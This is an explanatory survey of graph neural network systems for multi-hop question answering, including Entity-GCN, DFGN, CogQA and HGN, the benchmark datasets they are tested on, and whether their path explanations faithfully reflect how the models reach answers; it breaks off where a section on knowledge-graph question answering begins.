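# Graph neural networks for multi-hop question answering and the faithfulness of their explanations

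## Multi-hop questions, graph networks and what makes an explanation faithful

Multi-hop question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system must combine two or more separate facts to answer a question. *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?* (Shao, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the HotpotQA dataset: on what river is the hotel where Rand Paul held his 2016 presidential campaign event? One sentence in the accompanying text says that Paul announced his campaign at the Galt House in Louisville. Another says that the Galt House is the city's only hotel on the Ohio River. Both sentences mention the Galt House, so a system can combine them to reach the answer, "Ohio River".

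Since 2018 many researchers have built systems that turn such text, or a stored collection of facts, into a graph whose nodes stand for entities or sentences and whose edges link them. A graph neural network passes information along the edges, and the system then presents a few nodes or edges (Rand Paul, Galt House, Ohio River) as the steps that led to the answer. Much of the appeal is that people can check each step. But the steps help people understand the system only if it really took them. A system could also arrive at "Ohio River" by picking the only river in the text.

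A *hop* is one step from a fact or entity to the next. In *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) point out that the word is ambiguous, since a hop may lead from one document to another or between sections of a single long document. In their formal definition, a context may be a sentence, a document or an entry in a knowledge graph, and a question is multi-hop if some subset of $k$ contexts from a given set, with $k > 1$, entails the answer. A *reasoning chain* orders that subset so that each context leads to the next and the last leads to the answer. For the Galt House question, $k = 2$.

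Mavi and colleagues intend the condition $k > 1$ to exclude questions that can be answered from one context. The condition does not literally exclude them, because a context that is sufficient alone is still sufficient when a second is added. Dataset builders therefore have to exclude such questions by other means, and they have not always succeeded.

### The datasets

In *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017), Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel built the WikiHop dataset automatically from Wikipedia and its companion database of structured facts, Wikidata. They started from a fact such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India) and blanked out the last item, leaving the query (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?). They kept the query only if the article about the gardens did not state the answer. They then followed links between articles, in chains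 of at most three documents, and collected the documents that led to India along with those that led to wrong answers of the same type, such as Iran or Pakistan. A system receives these documents in random order, 13.7 of them on average, with a list of candidate answers but no labels showing which sentences matter for the answer.

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for a question that required both. The workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer, called *supporting facts*. In most cases a hyperlink connects the two paragraphs, and the linked entity is the *bridge entity*, like the Galt House in the river question. Other questions compare two entities, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams. In the widely used "distractor" setting, the system receives the two original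 ("gold") paragraphs shuffled with eight others that a keyword search retrieved from Wikipedia.

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as triples of head entity, relation and tail entity. Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) presented WebQSP in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*. It pairs questions with formal queries that retrieve the answers from Freebase, a large general-purpose knowledge graph. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, judged those questions "broad but simple" and made harder ones from them. They used a program to extend the queries and generate a stilted question from each, then paid crowd workers to reword the questions. In the resulting dataset, ComplexWebQuestions, 45% of the questions chain one relation to another ("Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?"),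 and another 45% impose two conditions on the same answer. The rest involve superlatives or comparisons.

The remaining two datasets use multiple-choice questions to test everyday and elementary scientific knowledge. Systems for them usually draw on ConceptNet, a graph of words and phrases. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) reports that the graph has over 21 million edges, among them (dog, HasA, tail). For each set of questions in *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) picked one ConceptNet concept, such as "river", and three others that share a relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". Workers wrote one question for each of the three, with only that concept as the right answer, and two more wrong choices brought the total to five.

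The workers who wrote CommonsenseQA's questions never saw the ConceptNet relation, and their questions often don't depend on it. "What do audiences clap for?" came from a relation about location, but answering it requires knowledge of social convention. CommonsenseQA therefore has no official path through the graph to check a system's path against.

To build OpenBookQA, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, 2018) gave workers one of 1,326 science facts and asked them to combine it with a piece of common knowledge. For example, metals conduct electricity and a suit of armor is made of metal, so a suit of armor conducts electricity. People score 88.9% on CommonsenseQA and close to 92% on OpenBookQA.

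| Dataset | Where the facts come from | Questions | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHop | Wikipedia paragraphs | 51,318 | one of a list of candidates, 19.8 on average |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia paragraphs | 112,779 | a span of text, or yes/no, with supporting facts |
| WebQSP | Freebase | 4,737 | entities or values in the graph |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Freebase | 34,689 | entities or values in the graph |
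| CommonsenseQA | common knowledge, usually from ConceptNet | 12,247 | one of five choices (chance: 20%) |
| OpenBookQA | science facts and common knowledge, usually from ConceptNet | 5,957 | one of four choices (chance: 25%) |

### How a graph neural network passes messages

A graph neural network (GNN) keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for every node and updates it layer by layer from what the node's neighbours send. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, write the general form as two equations:

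$$m^{(k)}_{u,v} = M^{(k)}\left(r_{u,v},\, h^{(k-1)}_u,\, h^{(k-1)}_v\right)$$

$$h^{(k)}_v = A^{(k)}\left(\left\{m^{(k)}_{u,v} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\right\}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the node that receives messages, $u$ is one of its neighbours, and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of all its neighbours. The vector $h_v^{(k)}$ represents node $v$ after layer $k$, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is its starting vector, which usually comes from a language model applied to the text. The edge between $u$ and $v$ has type $r_{u,v}$, such as "same sentence" in a document graph or "HasA" in ConceptNet. The learned message function $M^{(k)}$ turns these inputs into a message $m_{u,v}^{(k)}$ from $u$ to $v$. The aggregation function $A^{(k)}$ combines all the messages that arrive at $v$ into its new vector, typically by taking their mean, sum or maximum.

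Shao and colleagues connect two mentions if they occur in the same sentence or have the same wording. For the river question, leaving other entities aside, this gives a line of four nodes: Rand Paul, Galt House in the first sentence, Galt House in the second sentence, and Ohio River. Suppose each node holds a single number instead of a vector, starting at 1 for Rand Paul and 0 for the others. Each message is the sender's number, and each node keeps the largest number it receives. The 1 reaches the first Galt House node after one layer, the second after two, and Ohio River after three.

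Much of the interest in graph networks for multi-hop question answering rests on the idea that if each layer moves information one edge further, $k$ layers might carry out $k$ steps of inference, and the edges that mattered would show the reasoning. Shao and colleagues number the layers of their graph network as "hops". Schlichtkrull and colleagues, who study how to interpret such networks, call paths one of the most natural ways to show users a GNN's reasoning patterns.

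The equations only limit how far information can travel along the graph in $k$ layers, and a network may use much less than that limit allows. The number of layers needed also depends on how the builder draws the graph. A person sees two steps in the river question, but the four-node graph needs three layers, and a graph that merges the two Galt House nodes needs two.

In the model of Shao and colleagues, a large language model computes the starting vectors from the question and the selected paragraphs together, before the graph network runs. The vector for "Ohio River" may therefore already contain information about Rand Paul at layer 0, before any message has crossed an edge. A path drawn on the graph would also leave out that contribution.

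### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often conflated. The *plausibility* of an explanation is how convincing people find it, and its *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. To show how much the two can differ, they describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would work better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a right answer, but the highlights would carry no information about how the system decides.

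Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model. They also reject answer keys written by people. Such keys reflect how people think the task should be done, and wrong predictions need faithful explanations as much as right ones.

Their position conflicts with one use that Yang and colleagues proposed for HotpotQA's supporting facts, which was to test a model's explainability by comparing the sentences it selects with those the workers marked. A high score shows that the model selects the evidence a person would select. Such evidence helps a reader check the answer against the text, but the score measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

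*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, shows that a less plausible explanation can be more faithful. One of its datasets consists of CommonsenseQA questions in which annotators highlighted the words that support the answer. The researchers ranked the words of each question with LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. LIME's ranking agreed with the annotators slightly less than a random ranking did (0.544 against 0.594, where 1 is perfect). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's probability for its answer by 0.223 on average, while deleting randomly ranked words lowered it by 0.072.

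Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as binary. An explanation only approximates what the model does, so it loses information and will differ from the model's actual process for some inputs. Researchers who look for a counterexample can therefore nearly always find one, and showing that yet another method is unfaithful teaches little. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and for which kinds of input. For example, a path display might be trustworthy for bridge questions but not for comparison questions.

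### Sufficiency and necessity

Since nobody has a record of a model's true reasoning to compare with, researchers test consequences that a faithful explanation should have. An explanation has *sufficiency* if it alone preserves the model's prediction. It has *necessity* if removing or changing it changes the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues put a number on each. Let $x$ be the full input, $r$ the part offered as the explanation, $x \backslash r$ the input without that part, and $m(\cdot)_j$ the probability that the model gives to its original answer $j$:

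$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \backslash r)_j$$

The scales run in opposite directions. A sufficient explanation scores near zero on the first formula, because the model is about as confident with the explanation alone as with the full input. Comprehensiveness, which is called necessity here, is high when the model's confidence falls after the explanation is removed.

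A toy task from Schlichtkrull and colleagues shows why one measure is not enough. A model must decide whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones, which it does by counting both. Suppose the graph has five black edges and three blue, and the proposed explanation is a single black edge. The explanation is sufficient, because the model still answers "more black" when given only that edge. It is not necessary, because removing that edge from the full graph leaves four black edges against three blue, and the answer stays the same. It also misdescribes the model, which counted all eight edges. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this failure *hindsight bias*. A search that starts from the known answer finds the smallest set of edges that could have produced it, regardless of how the model originally reached it.

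An explanation can pass both tests and still be incomplete. All five black edges together are sufficient, and removing them flips the answer, but the explanation omits the blue edges that the model also counted.

Jacovi and Goldberg observe that tests which erase parts of the input assume that each part contributes independently of the others, an assumption they do not endorse. This assumption fails for reasoning chains. If a model does reason through the Galt House, deleting either sentence breaks the chain, so each sentence appears responsible for the whole answer. If the text offers a second route to the Ohio River, deleting either route alone does not change the answer, so neither appears to contribute.

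### Retraining a model and testing a frozen one

After removing something, an experimenter can either train a new model without it or run the old model with its parameters frozen. Papers often call both methods "ablation", although they test different things.

A retraining test shows whether a part is needed for the task. Shao and colleagues ran one by removing the whole graph network from their question answering model and comparing the accuracy of models with and without it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to inputs. Its procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the inputs that an explanation method ranks as most important, retrains the model on the rest and measures how far accuracy falls.

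Testing a frozen model shows whether that particular model uses the part. DeYoung and colleagues compute their two scores this way, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues also keep the original parameters fixed when they mask edges. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, similarly says that erasing inputs without retraining measures one particular model, while ROAR gives more information about which features of the dataset matter.

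A model retrained without the graph may keep its accuracy on HotpotQA because it has learned to answer another way, perhaps by connecting the two Galt House sentences inside the language model. The original model may still have relied entirely on the graph, and a path taken from it could be perfectly faithful. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) shows how far such substitution can go in image experiments. With three of the explanation methods tested, retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Hooker and colleagues note that when several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them have been removed.

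A fall in accuracy after retraining is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the part helped on average under that training procedure. It does not show that the original model's answer to the river question depended on the part, let alone that the model used it in the way a displayed path suggests.

Frozen tests have the opposite limits. If scrambling the graph changes a trained model's answers, the model was sensitive to the graph, but another model might do equally well without one. If the answers stay the same, the model did not depend on the graph for those questions, but this could be due to poor training, and a model that used the graph might still do better.

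Altering the input can also cause false alarms, because the model's output may change simply because the altered input is unlike its training data. Graph networks are prone to this. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that a network trained on graphs with many edges per node can become unstable when most of those edges are removed. They therefore replace an edge's message with a learned baseline vector instead of deleting the edge, and call the edge *superfluous* if the prediction stays the same.

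Hooker and colleagues chose retraining because it removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores connected with how blurry an importance map is. There were already signs of this in the 2021 image experiments, where smoothing one method's map made it score as well as the best methods.

The description of an experiment does not always make clear whether the model was frozen or retrained. Researchers can give each question another question's graph in either case. Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, did this with ConceptNet graphs and retrained the model for each experiment, using ten random seeds. Their accuracy figures therefore show what models can learn to do when the graph is useless, but not how a model trained on the right graphs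 would react to a wrong one.

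## How documents become graphs and information moves across hops

The first systems tested on WikiHop joined all the documents for a query into one long text and ran an ordinary reading model over it. Two related sentences could then be a thousand words apart, with unrelated articles in between. In a graph, an edge can connect two mentions directly, however far apart they are in the text. *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2018) used this idea in a system called Entity-GCN, and later systems borrowed much of its design.

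### Building the graph in Entity-GCN

In an example from De Cao and colleagues, the task is to find the country of Thorildsplan, a small park. One document says the park is in Stockholm, another says Stockholm is the capital of Sweden, and the candidate answers include Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Italy. Entity-GCN creates one node for each mention of Thorildsplan or of a candidate, so a country mentioned three times gets three nodes.

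The system first looks for exact matches of the names. A coreference program, which works out which phrases and pronouns refer to the same thing, then adds mentions such as "the park" or "it". If the program ties a mention to more than one entity, Entity-GCN drops that mention. Four types of edge connect the nodes:

- Same-document edges join mentions that occur in one document.
- Match edges join mentions with identical wording, within or across documents.
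- Coreference edges join mentions that the coreference program assigns to the same entity.
- Complement edges join every pair of nodes that the other three rules leave unconnected.

De Cao and colleagues added the complement edges to keep the graph connected. As a side effect, these edges make every node a neighbour of every other node, so the graph still labels the type of connection between mentions but no longer limits which ones can exchange information in one layer.

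### The update rule

The starting vectors come from ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector based on the sentence around it. De Cao and colleagues kept ELMo's parameters fixed, so they could compute the vectors for all mentions once and store them. A small trained network then combines each mention's vector with a query vector to produce $h_v^{(0)}$.

Entity-GCN passes messages with a relational graph convolutional network, a type of GNN that learns a separate transformation for each edge type. At layer $k$ it first computes a proposed update $c_v$ for node $v$:

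$$c_v^{(k)} = f_s\left(h_v^{(k-1)}\right) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(v)|}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)}\;\sum_{r \in R_{u,v}} f_r\left(h_u^{(k-1)}\right)$$

The function $f_s$ transforms the node's own vector, and $f_r$ transforms a neighbour's vector according to the edge type $r$. $R_{u,v}$ is the set of edge types between the two nodes. It can contain more than one type because two mentions can share a document and also have the same wording. Dividing by the number of neighbours, $|\mathcal{N}(v)|$, turns the sum into an average.

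A gate then decides how much of the proposal to accept:

$$g_v^{(k)} = \sigma\left(f_a\left([c_v^{(k)}, h_v^{(k-1)}]\right)\right)$$

$$h_v^{(k)} = g_v^{(k)} \odot \tanh\left(c_v^{(k)}\right) + \left(1 - g_v^{(k)}\right) \odot h_v^{(k-1)}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The node keeps its old value, unaffected by its neighbours, where the gate is 0, and takes the new value where the gate is 1. A node that already holds the necessary information can therefore keep it through the remaining layers.

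Every layer reuses the same functions $f_s$, $f_r$ and $f_a$, so an extra layer adds computation but no new parameters. De Cao and colleagues tried one to seven layers and chose three, because accuracy stayed about the same with more. They also found that the gates kept more of the old vector at each successive layer.

### Two rounds on the river question

A small calculation shows what such an update can and cannot do. If the two Galt House mentions share one node, the river question gives a line of three nodes, with Galt House between Rand Paul and Ohio River. Suppose each node holds a single number, the transformations leave numbers unchanged, there is no tanh, and every gate equals one half. The update then adds half the average of a node's neighbours to the node's own number.

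The invented starting numbers are 8 for Rand Paul, 4 for Galt House and 2 for Ohio River. In the first round, Galt House adds half the average of its neighbours' numbers, 8 and 2, and rises from 4 to 6.5. Ohio River, whose only neighbour is Galt House, adds half of 4 and rises from 2 to 4. In the second round, Ohio River adds half of 6.5 and reaches 7.25. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation with Rand Paul's starting number changed from 8 to 0.

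| | Rand Paul | Galt House | Ohio River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| After layer 1 | 10 | 6.5 | 4 |
| After layer 2 | 13.25 | 10 | 7.25 |
| Start, with Rand Paul at 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| After layer 2 | 4.25 | 6 | 6.25 |

After one layer, the Ohio River node has a value of 4 in both versions, so the Rand Paul node has not yet affected it. After two layers, its value is 7.25 in one version and 6.25 in the other, because information from Rand Paul has reached it through Galt House.

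The limit of one edge per layer determines which nodes could have influenced Ohio River, but not how much each of them did. With these numbers, the 7.25 at Ohio River breaks down as follows:

$$7.25 = \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 8 + 1 \cdot 4 + \tfrac{9}{8}\cdot 2 = 1 + 4 + 2.25$$

Of Ohio River's final number, 1 comes from Rand Paul, 4 from Galt House, and 2.25 from its own starting number. Suppose the system picks the candidate with the highest number, and a rival, the Kentucky River, ends on 5. Ohio River wins whether Rand Paul starts at 8 or at 0, so the answer does not depend on Rand Paul's information, even though that information reached Ohio River.

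The influence can also vanish. Each node has its own gate, and training might lead the gate at Galt House to close in the first layer. Galt House then stays at 4, and Ohio River ends on 6 whatever number Rand Paul starts with. The graph still contains the path from Rand Paul to Ohio River and the network still has two layers, so someone who looked only at the graph and the number of layers could not tell this network from the first one.

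The limit excludes nothing in Entity-GCN. Its complement edges would join Rand Paul directly to Ohio River, so a single layer could carry information between them.

### From mentions to an answer

After the last layer, Entity-GCN computes a score for each mention from the mention's final vector and the query vector. A candidate's score is the highest score among its mentions, and the model chooses the candidate with the highest score as the answer. Sweden can therefore be chosen because of a single high-scoring mention, even if its other mentions are uninformative.

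In 2018, a single Entity-GCN model answered 67.6% of WikiHop's test questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier system. A combination of five models reached 71.2%, while people scored 74.1%. Coreference edges raised accuracy on the validation questions from 64.8% to 65.3% but lowered it on the test questions from 67.6% to 66.4%.

De Cao and colleagues also trained versions of the model with parts missing. They tested them on the ordinary validation questions and on a masked set, in which a placeholder such as "MASK1" replaces every mention of a candidate. Masking hides what the names mean but makes all mentions of the same candidate easy to match.

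| Version of Entity-GCN | Ordinary (%) | Masked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full single model | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| No graph network | 62.4 | 63.2 |
| All nodes connected, no edge types | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| No same-document edges | 62.9 | 65.8 |
| No match edges | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| No coreference edges | 64.8 | not applicable |
| No complement edges | 64.1 | 70.3 |
| Edges predicted by the model | 61.5 | 56.4 |

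De Cao and colleagues concluded that WikiHop requires multi-hop inference, since their best model, an ensemble of five, beat a single model without a graph network by 6.1 points on ordinary questions and 8.4 on masked ones. In a comparison of single models, the graph network added 2.7 points on ordinary questions and 7.2 on masked ones. Without it, the model still answered 62.4% of the ordinary questions correctly, using only the query and the text around each mention.

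The edge types account for nearly all of the benefit. On the ordinary questions, a fully connected graph with no edge types scored only 0.3 points higher than using no graph network. The model also failed to learn useful edges by itself, as the last row shows.

A further test replaced ELMo with GloVe, which assigns a word the same vector in every sentence. Accuracy was 59.2% with the graph network and 51.2% without it, a gap of 8 points compared with 2.7 under ELMo. The graph network helped more when the text encoder was weaker, and much stronger encoders appeared soon afterward.

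### Other graphs for WikiHop

At about the same time, Song, Wang and colleagues (2018) built the system that scored 65.4%, which they describe in *Exploring Graph-structured Passage Representation for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension with Graph Neural Networks*. Their graph connects distant mentions of the same entity, pronouns with the entities they refer to, and different entities within 20 words of each other. It has no complement edges, so distance in the graph does limit what information can travel between nodes. Accuracy rose up to three rounds of message passing and then fell slightly. They suggest this may be because more rounds bring in more noise.

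Song and colleagues found no benefit from treating edge types differently, whereas Entity-GCN lost most of its advantage without edge types. This is probably because the graphs differ. In Song and colleagues' graph, an edge already indicates that two mentions are related. In Entity-GCN, every pair of mentions has an edge, so only the edge's type is informative.

Their system also scores each mention before the first round of message passing and after every round, then takes a weighted sum of the scores. A mention's final score can therefore come partly, or even mostly, from a vector computed before any messages were passed.

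Entity-GCN represents the whole query as a single vector, so its graph network never compares a mention with individual query words. *BAG* (Cao, Fang and Tao, 2019) adds this comparison. Its system keeps two edge types, one for identical names in different documents and one for mentions in the same document, and runs five layers with shared parameters. It then calculates the similarity between every node and every query word, and uses these similarities as attention weights. Each node receives an average of the query words, weighted toward those most relevant to it, and the system also weights the nodes by their relevance to the query.

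BAG uses the graph network's output only to calculate the similarities. It then averages the vectors from before the first layer and passes them to the final scoring network. Messages between nodes can therefore change the answer only by shifting the attention weights. BAG adds up the probabilities of a candidate's mentions instead of taking the highest, which favours candidates that the documents mention often.

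BAG scored 69.0% on the WikiHop test set. On the validation set it scored 66.5%, compared with 63.1% without the attention step and 63.3% without the graph network. The two parts were about equally valuable, and neither helped much without the other.

Entity-GCN and BAG build their nodes from the candidate list, which can leave out the entity that connects two facts. Cao and colleagues argue that the candidates already include every entity needed for an answer. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2020) give a counterexample in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension across Documents with Path-based Graph Convolutional Network*. The query asks where the mathematician Alexander John Ellis died. One document says he is buried in Kensal Green Cemetery, and another places the cemetery partly in Kensington, the expected answer. The cemetery is not among the candidates, so it gets no node. In those two passages,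 only complement edges would link Ellis to Kensington, and they would link him in the same way to the wrong candidates.

Tang and colleagues search the documents for chains that run from the subject of the query to a candidate answer and add the entities in between as nodes. Their model scored 70.8% on the validation questions with these nodes and 69.1% without them, a small gain given that these entities are supposed to be the middle step of the reasoning. On the test set, a single model reached 72.5% and a combination of models reached 78.3%, above the human score.

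### Returning from the graph to the text

A HotpotQA answer can be any stretch of text, so it may not be a node in an entity graph. *Dynamically Fused Graph Network for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Xiao, Qu and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces DFGN, a system that passes information from the text to the graph and back. DFGN first selects relevant paragraphs and recognises up to 40 named entities in them. It connects entities that share a sentence or have the same wording, and connects the entity in a paragraph's title to the others in that paragraph.

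DFGN gets its starting vectors from BERT, a large pretrained language model released in 2018. It runs BERT over the question and all selected paragraphs as one sequence, which Xiao and colleagues found to work better than encoding the question separately. BERT's vectors can already combine the question with all the paragraphs, like the starting vectors in Shao and colleagues' model, whereas ELMo's vector for a mention in Entity-GCN reflected only the text around that mention.

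Each reasoning step, which Xiao and colleagues call a fusion block, begins by pooling the vectors of an entity's words into a node vector $e_i$. DFGN then calculates a soft mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each entity:

$$m_i^{(t)} = \sigma\left(\frac{\tilde{q}^{(t-1)}\, V^{(t)}\, e_i^{(t-1)}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{q}$ is the average of the question's word vectors, $V$ is a learned matrix and $d$ is the vector size. DFGN multiplies each node's vector by its mask value before the node sends any message, so an entity with a mask near 0 sends almost nothing. Attention weights determine how each node divides its message among its neighbours, whereas Entity-GCN gives all neighbours equal weight.

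On the river question, DFGN is meant to produce a high mask value for Rand Paul in the first step, and his node sends a message to Galt House. DFGN then updates the question's vectors with the new entity vectors. In the second step, the updated question should produce a high mask value for Galt House, whose node sends a message to Ohio River.

To train the masks to follow this course, Xiao and colleagues search outward from the entities in the question, edge by edge, and penalise masks that differ from the result. The order in which the masks highlight entities therefore comes partly from the researchers, which matters when the masks are later used as explanations.

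At the end of each step, DFGN attaches each entity's new vector to the words of that entity. A recurrent network then runs through the whole text, so words outside the entities can also receive information from the graph. After two steps, the system predicts the start and end of the answer from the word vectors.

The mask and the question update each improved DFGN a little. The full model scored 69.2 on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, compared with 68.3 without the mask and 68.0 without the question update.

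The graph was often incomplete. In 31.3% of the validation questions, the recognition program found no entity in at least one supporting sentence, so no path through the graph could reach that sentence. DFGN could still answer such questions because BERT still encodes the sentence's words. Where the graph covered the evidence, it could be dense. In the similar graph that Shao and colleagues built, about 29% of entity pairs were connected on average, so information from a large part of the graph could reach any node in two layers.

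### Growing the graph while reading

DFGN receives ten paragraphs and builds its graph from them. In the harder "fullwiki" version of HotpotQA, a system has to find its evidence in all of Wikipedia. *Cognitive Graph for Multi-Hop Reading Comprehension at Scale* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) presents Cognitive Graph QA (CogQA) for this setting. CogQA starts with a few nodes and adds the rest as it reads.

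BERT first reads the question together with the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article for each entity the question names. It marks possible answers and entities whose articles are worth reading next. Each becomes a new node, with an edge from the article where BERT found it. When the system opens the next article, it also gives BERT the sentence that led there, which Ding and colleagues call a clue. If a later article points back to an earlier entity, the system rereads that entity's article with the new clue. It stops when there is nothing left to read or the graph is large enough.

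For the river question, CogQA might open the article on Rand Paul's campaign and mark "Galt House". It would then open the hotel's article, using the sentence about the campaign event as a clue, and mark "Ohio River" as a possible answer. A graph neural network passes messages along the edges, and a small scoring network picks one of the answer nodes. For a yes-or-no comparison, the system classifies the difference between the two entities' vectors.

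In CogQA, information crosses a hop both as a message between node vectors and as plain text in the clue. The text appears to account for most of the system's gain over the original HotpotQA baseline. A version without the graph network still expanded its graph, and it answered with the span to which BERT gave the highest probability. It scored 45.0 on answer F1, compared with 49.4 for the full system and 32.9 for the baseline.

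An edge between two articles also has a more definite meaning here than in Entity-GCN. It shows that BERT marked the second entity while reading about the first, but not whether the final choice among the answer nodes depended on that step.

Ding and colleagues first described the graph network as updating each node when the system visits it during reading. They then tried updating all nodes together for several rounds after the graph was complete. They saw no apparent difference in accuracy and adopted the second method because it is more efficient. The order in which the system reads therefore does not determine the order in which messages pass between nodes.

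### Sentences, paragraphs and questions as nodes

Named entities are awkward nodes for HotpotQA because the recognition program misses some and adds irrelevant ones. *Select, Answer and Explain* (Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses whole sentences as nodes instead. Its system, SAE, first picks two documents by comparing all ten with one another, then runs BERT over the question and both documents together. Edges join sentences from the same document. They also join sentences from different documents if the two share a name or noun phrase, or if each contains one from the question. The update rule is similar to Entity-GCN's and uses the same kind of gate.

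SAE predicts the answer span directly from BERT's word vectors, before the graph network runs. The graph network then selects the supporting sentences and decides whether the answer is a span, "yes" or "no". The span prediction influences the graph, because words that look like the start or end of the answer receive more weight in their sentence's vector, but messages passed between sentences cannot change the predicted span. For the river question, they cannot change "Ohio River" into another river, although a wrong decision about the answer type could replace it with "yes".

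Tu and colleagues designed the edges between documents to carry the reasoning from one document to the next, but they contributed little even to these tasks, and less than the edges within a document. The full system got both the answer and the supporting sentences exactly right 39.9% of the time. This fell to 39.2% without either type of cross-document edge and to 38.2% without same-document edges.

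*Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced HGN, whose graph has one node for the question and others for paragraphs, sentences and entities. The question connects to paragraphs and to the entities it names. Paragraphs connect to their sentences and to one another, and sentences connect to their entities, to neighbouring sentences and to any paragraph they link to on Wikipedia. HGN learns separate attention weights for each of these seven edge types.

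Part of the multi-hop work happens before message passing starts. HGN selects paragraphs whose titles match the question, then follows their hyperlinks to find the paragraph for the second hop. If the article on the campaign links to the Galt House, HGN gets from one to the other through a link that Wikipedia's editors added.

Fang and colleagues describe a single round of message passing in their equations. The shortest route from the question node to the "Ohio River" node would take three edges, passing through a paragraph and a sentence. One round cannot cover that distance, but this is not the only way HGN combines information. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, has already encoded the question and paragraphs together. After the round, each word in the text also draws on an average of all the nodes, weighted by learned weights. A gate merges this average with the word's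 own vector, and HGN predicts the answer span from the merged vectors. Any node can therefore influence any word at this stage, regardless of distance in the graph.

HGN also predicts an answer among the entity nodes, but only as an additional training signal. The final answer always comes from the text. Adding entity nodes to a graph of paragraphs and sentences raised joint F1, which combines the scores for the answer and the supporting sentences, only from 73.8 to 74.1. Edges among paragraphs and among sentences added another 0.2 points.

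### Imposing an order on the hops

As implemented, all these systems update every node at once in each round of message passing. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit Graph Reasoning Fusing Knowledge and Contextual Information for Multi-hop Question Answering*, object that this ignores the order of the clues and makes it hard to explain how they pass through the graph. For example, Ohio River receives its first message from Galt House in the same round that Galt House receives its first message from Rand Paul, so the procedure doesn't show which step comes first.

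KIFGraph starts from HGN's graph and adds edges based on meaning. A coreference program connects a sentence containing a pronoun to the entity the pronoun refers to, and another program extracts simple statements such as (Carol, directed by, Todd Haynes). KIFGraph also uses masks like those of DFGN to weaken irrelevant nodes. It then updates the graph in two stages, starting with nodes related to the entities in the question ("direct clues") and then moving to the remaining nodes ("indirect clues").

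One example question asks which 2015 film directed by Todd Haynes starred the actor John Magaro. The nodes for Haynes and Magaro belong to the first stage, and the node for the answer, *Carol*, belongs to the second. Those first two nodes have already been updated when the *Carol* node receives its messages.

Two stages capture only part of the order that Deng and colleagues want. The river question mentions neither the Galt House nor the Ohio River, so both would count as indirect clues. KIFGraph would update them in the same stage, leaving the step from the hotel to the river still unordered.

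Deng and colleagues tested the order by reversing it. Joint F1 was 74.64 with direct clues first and 73.89 with indirect clues first, so reversing the order lowered the score slightly. But putting direct clues first brought almost no gain over using masks without stages, which scored 74.60. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' observation that the timing of updates made no apparent difference in CogQA.

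The fixed order makes the procedure easier to describe, but it determines only when each node receives messages. As in HGN, RoBERTa may already have encoded in the vector for *Carol* the information that the direct clues would send it.

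## How graph networks answer questions over a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph already has labelled edges, so a system does not have to build them from text as Entity-GCN and DFGN do. But it must find the few edges, among millions, that matter for the question.

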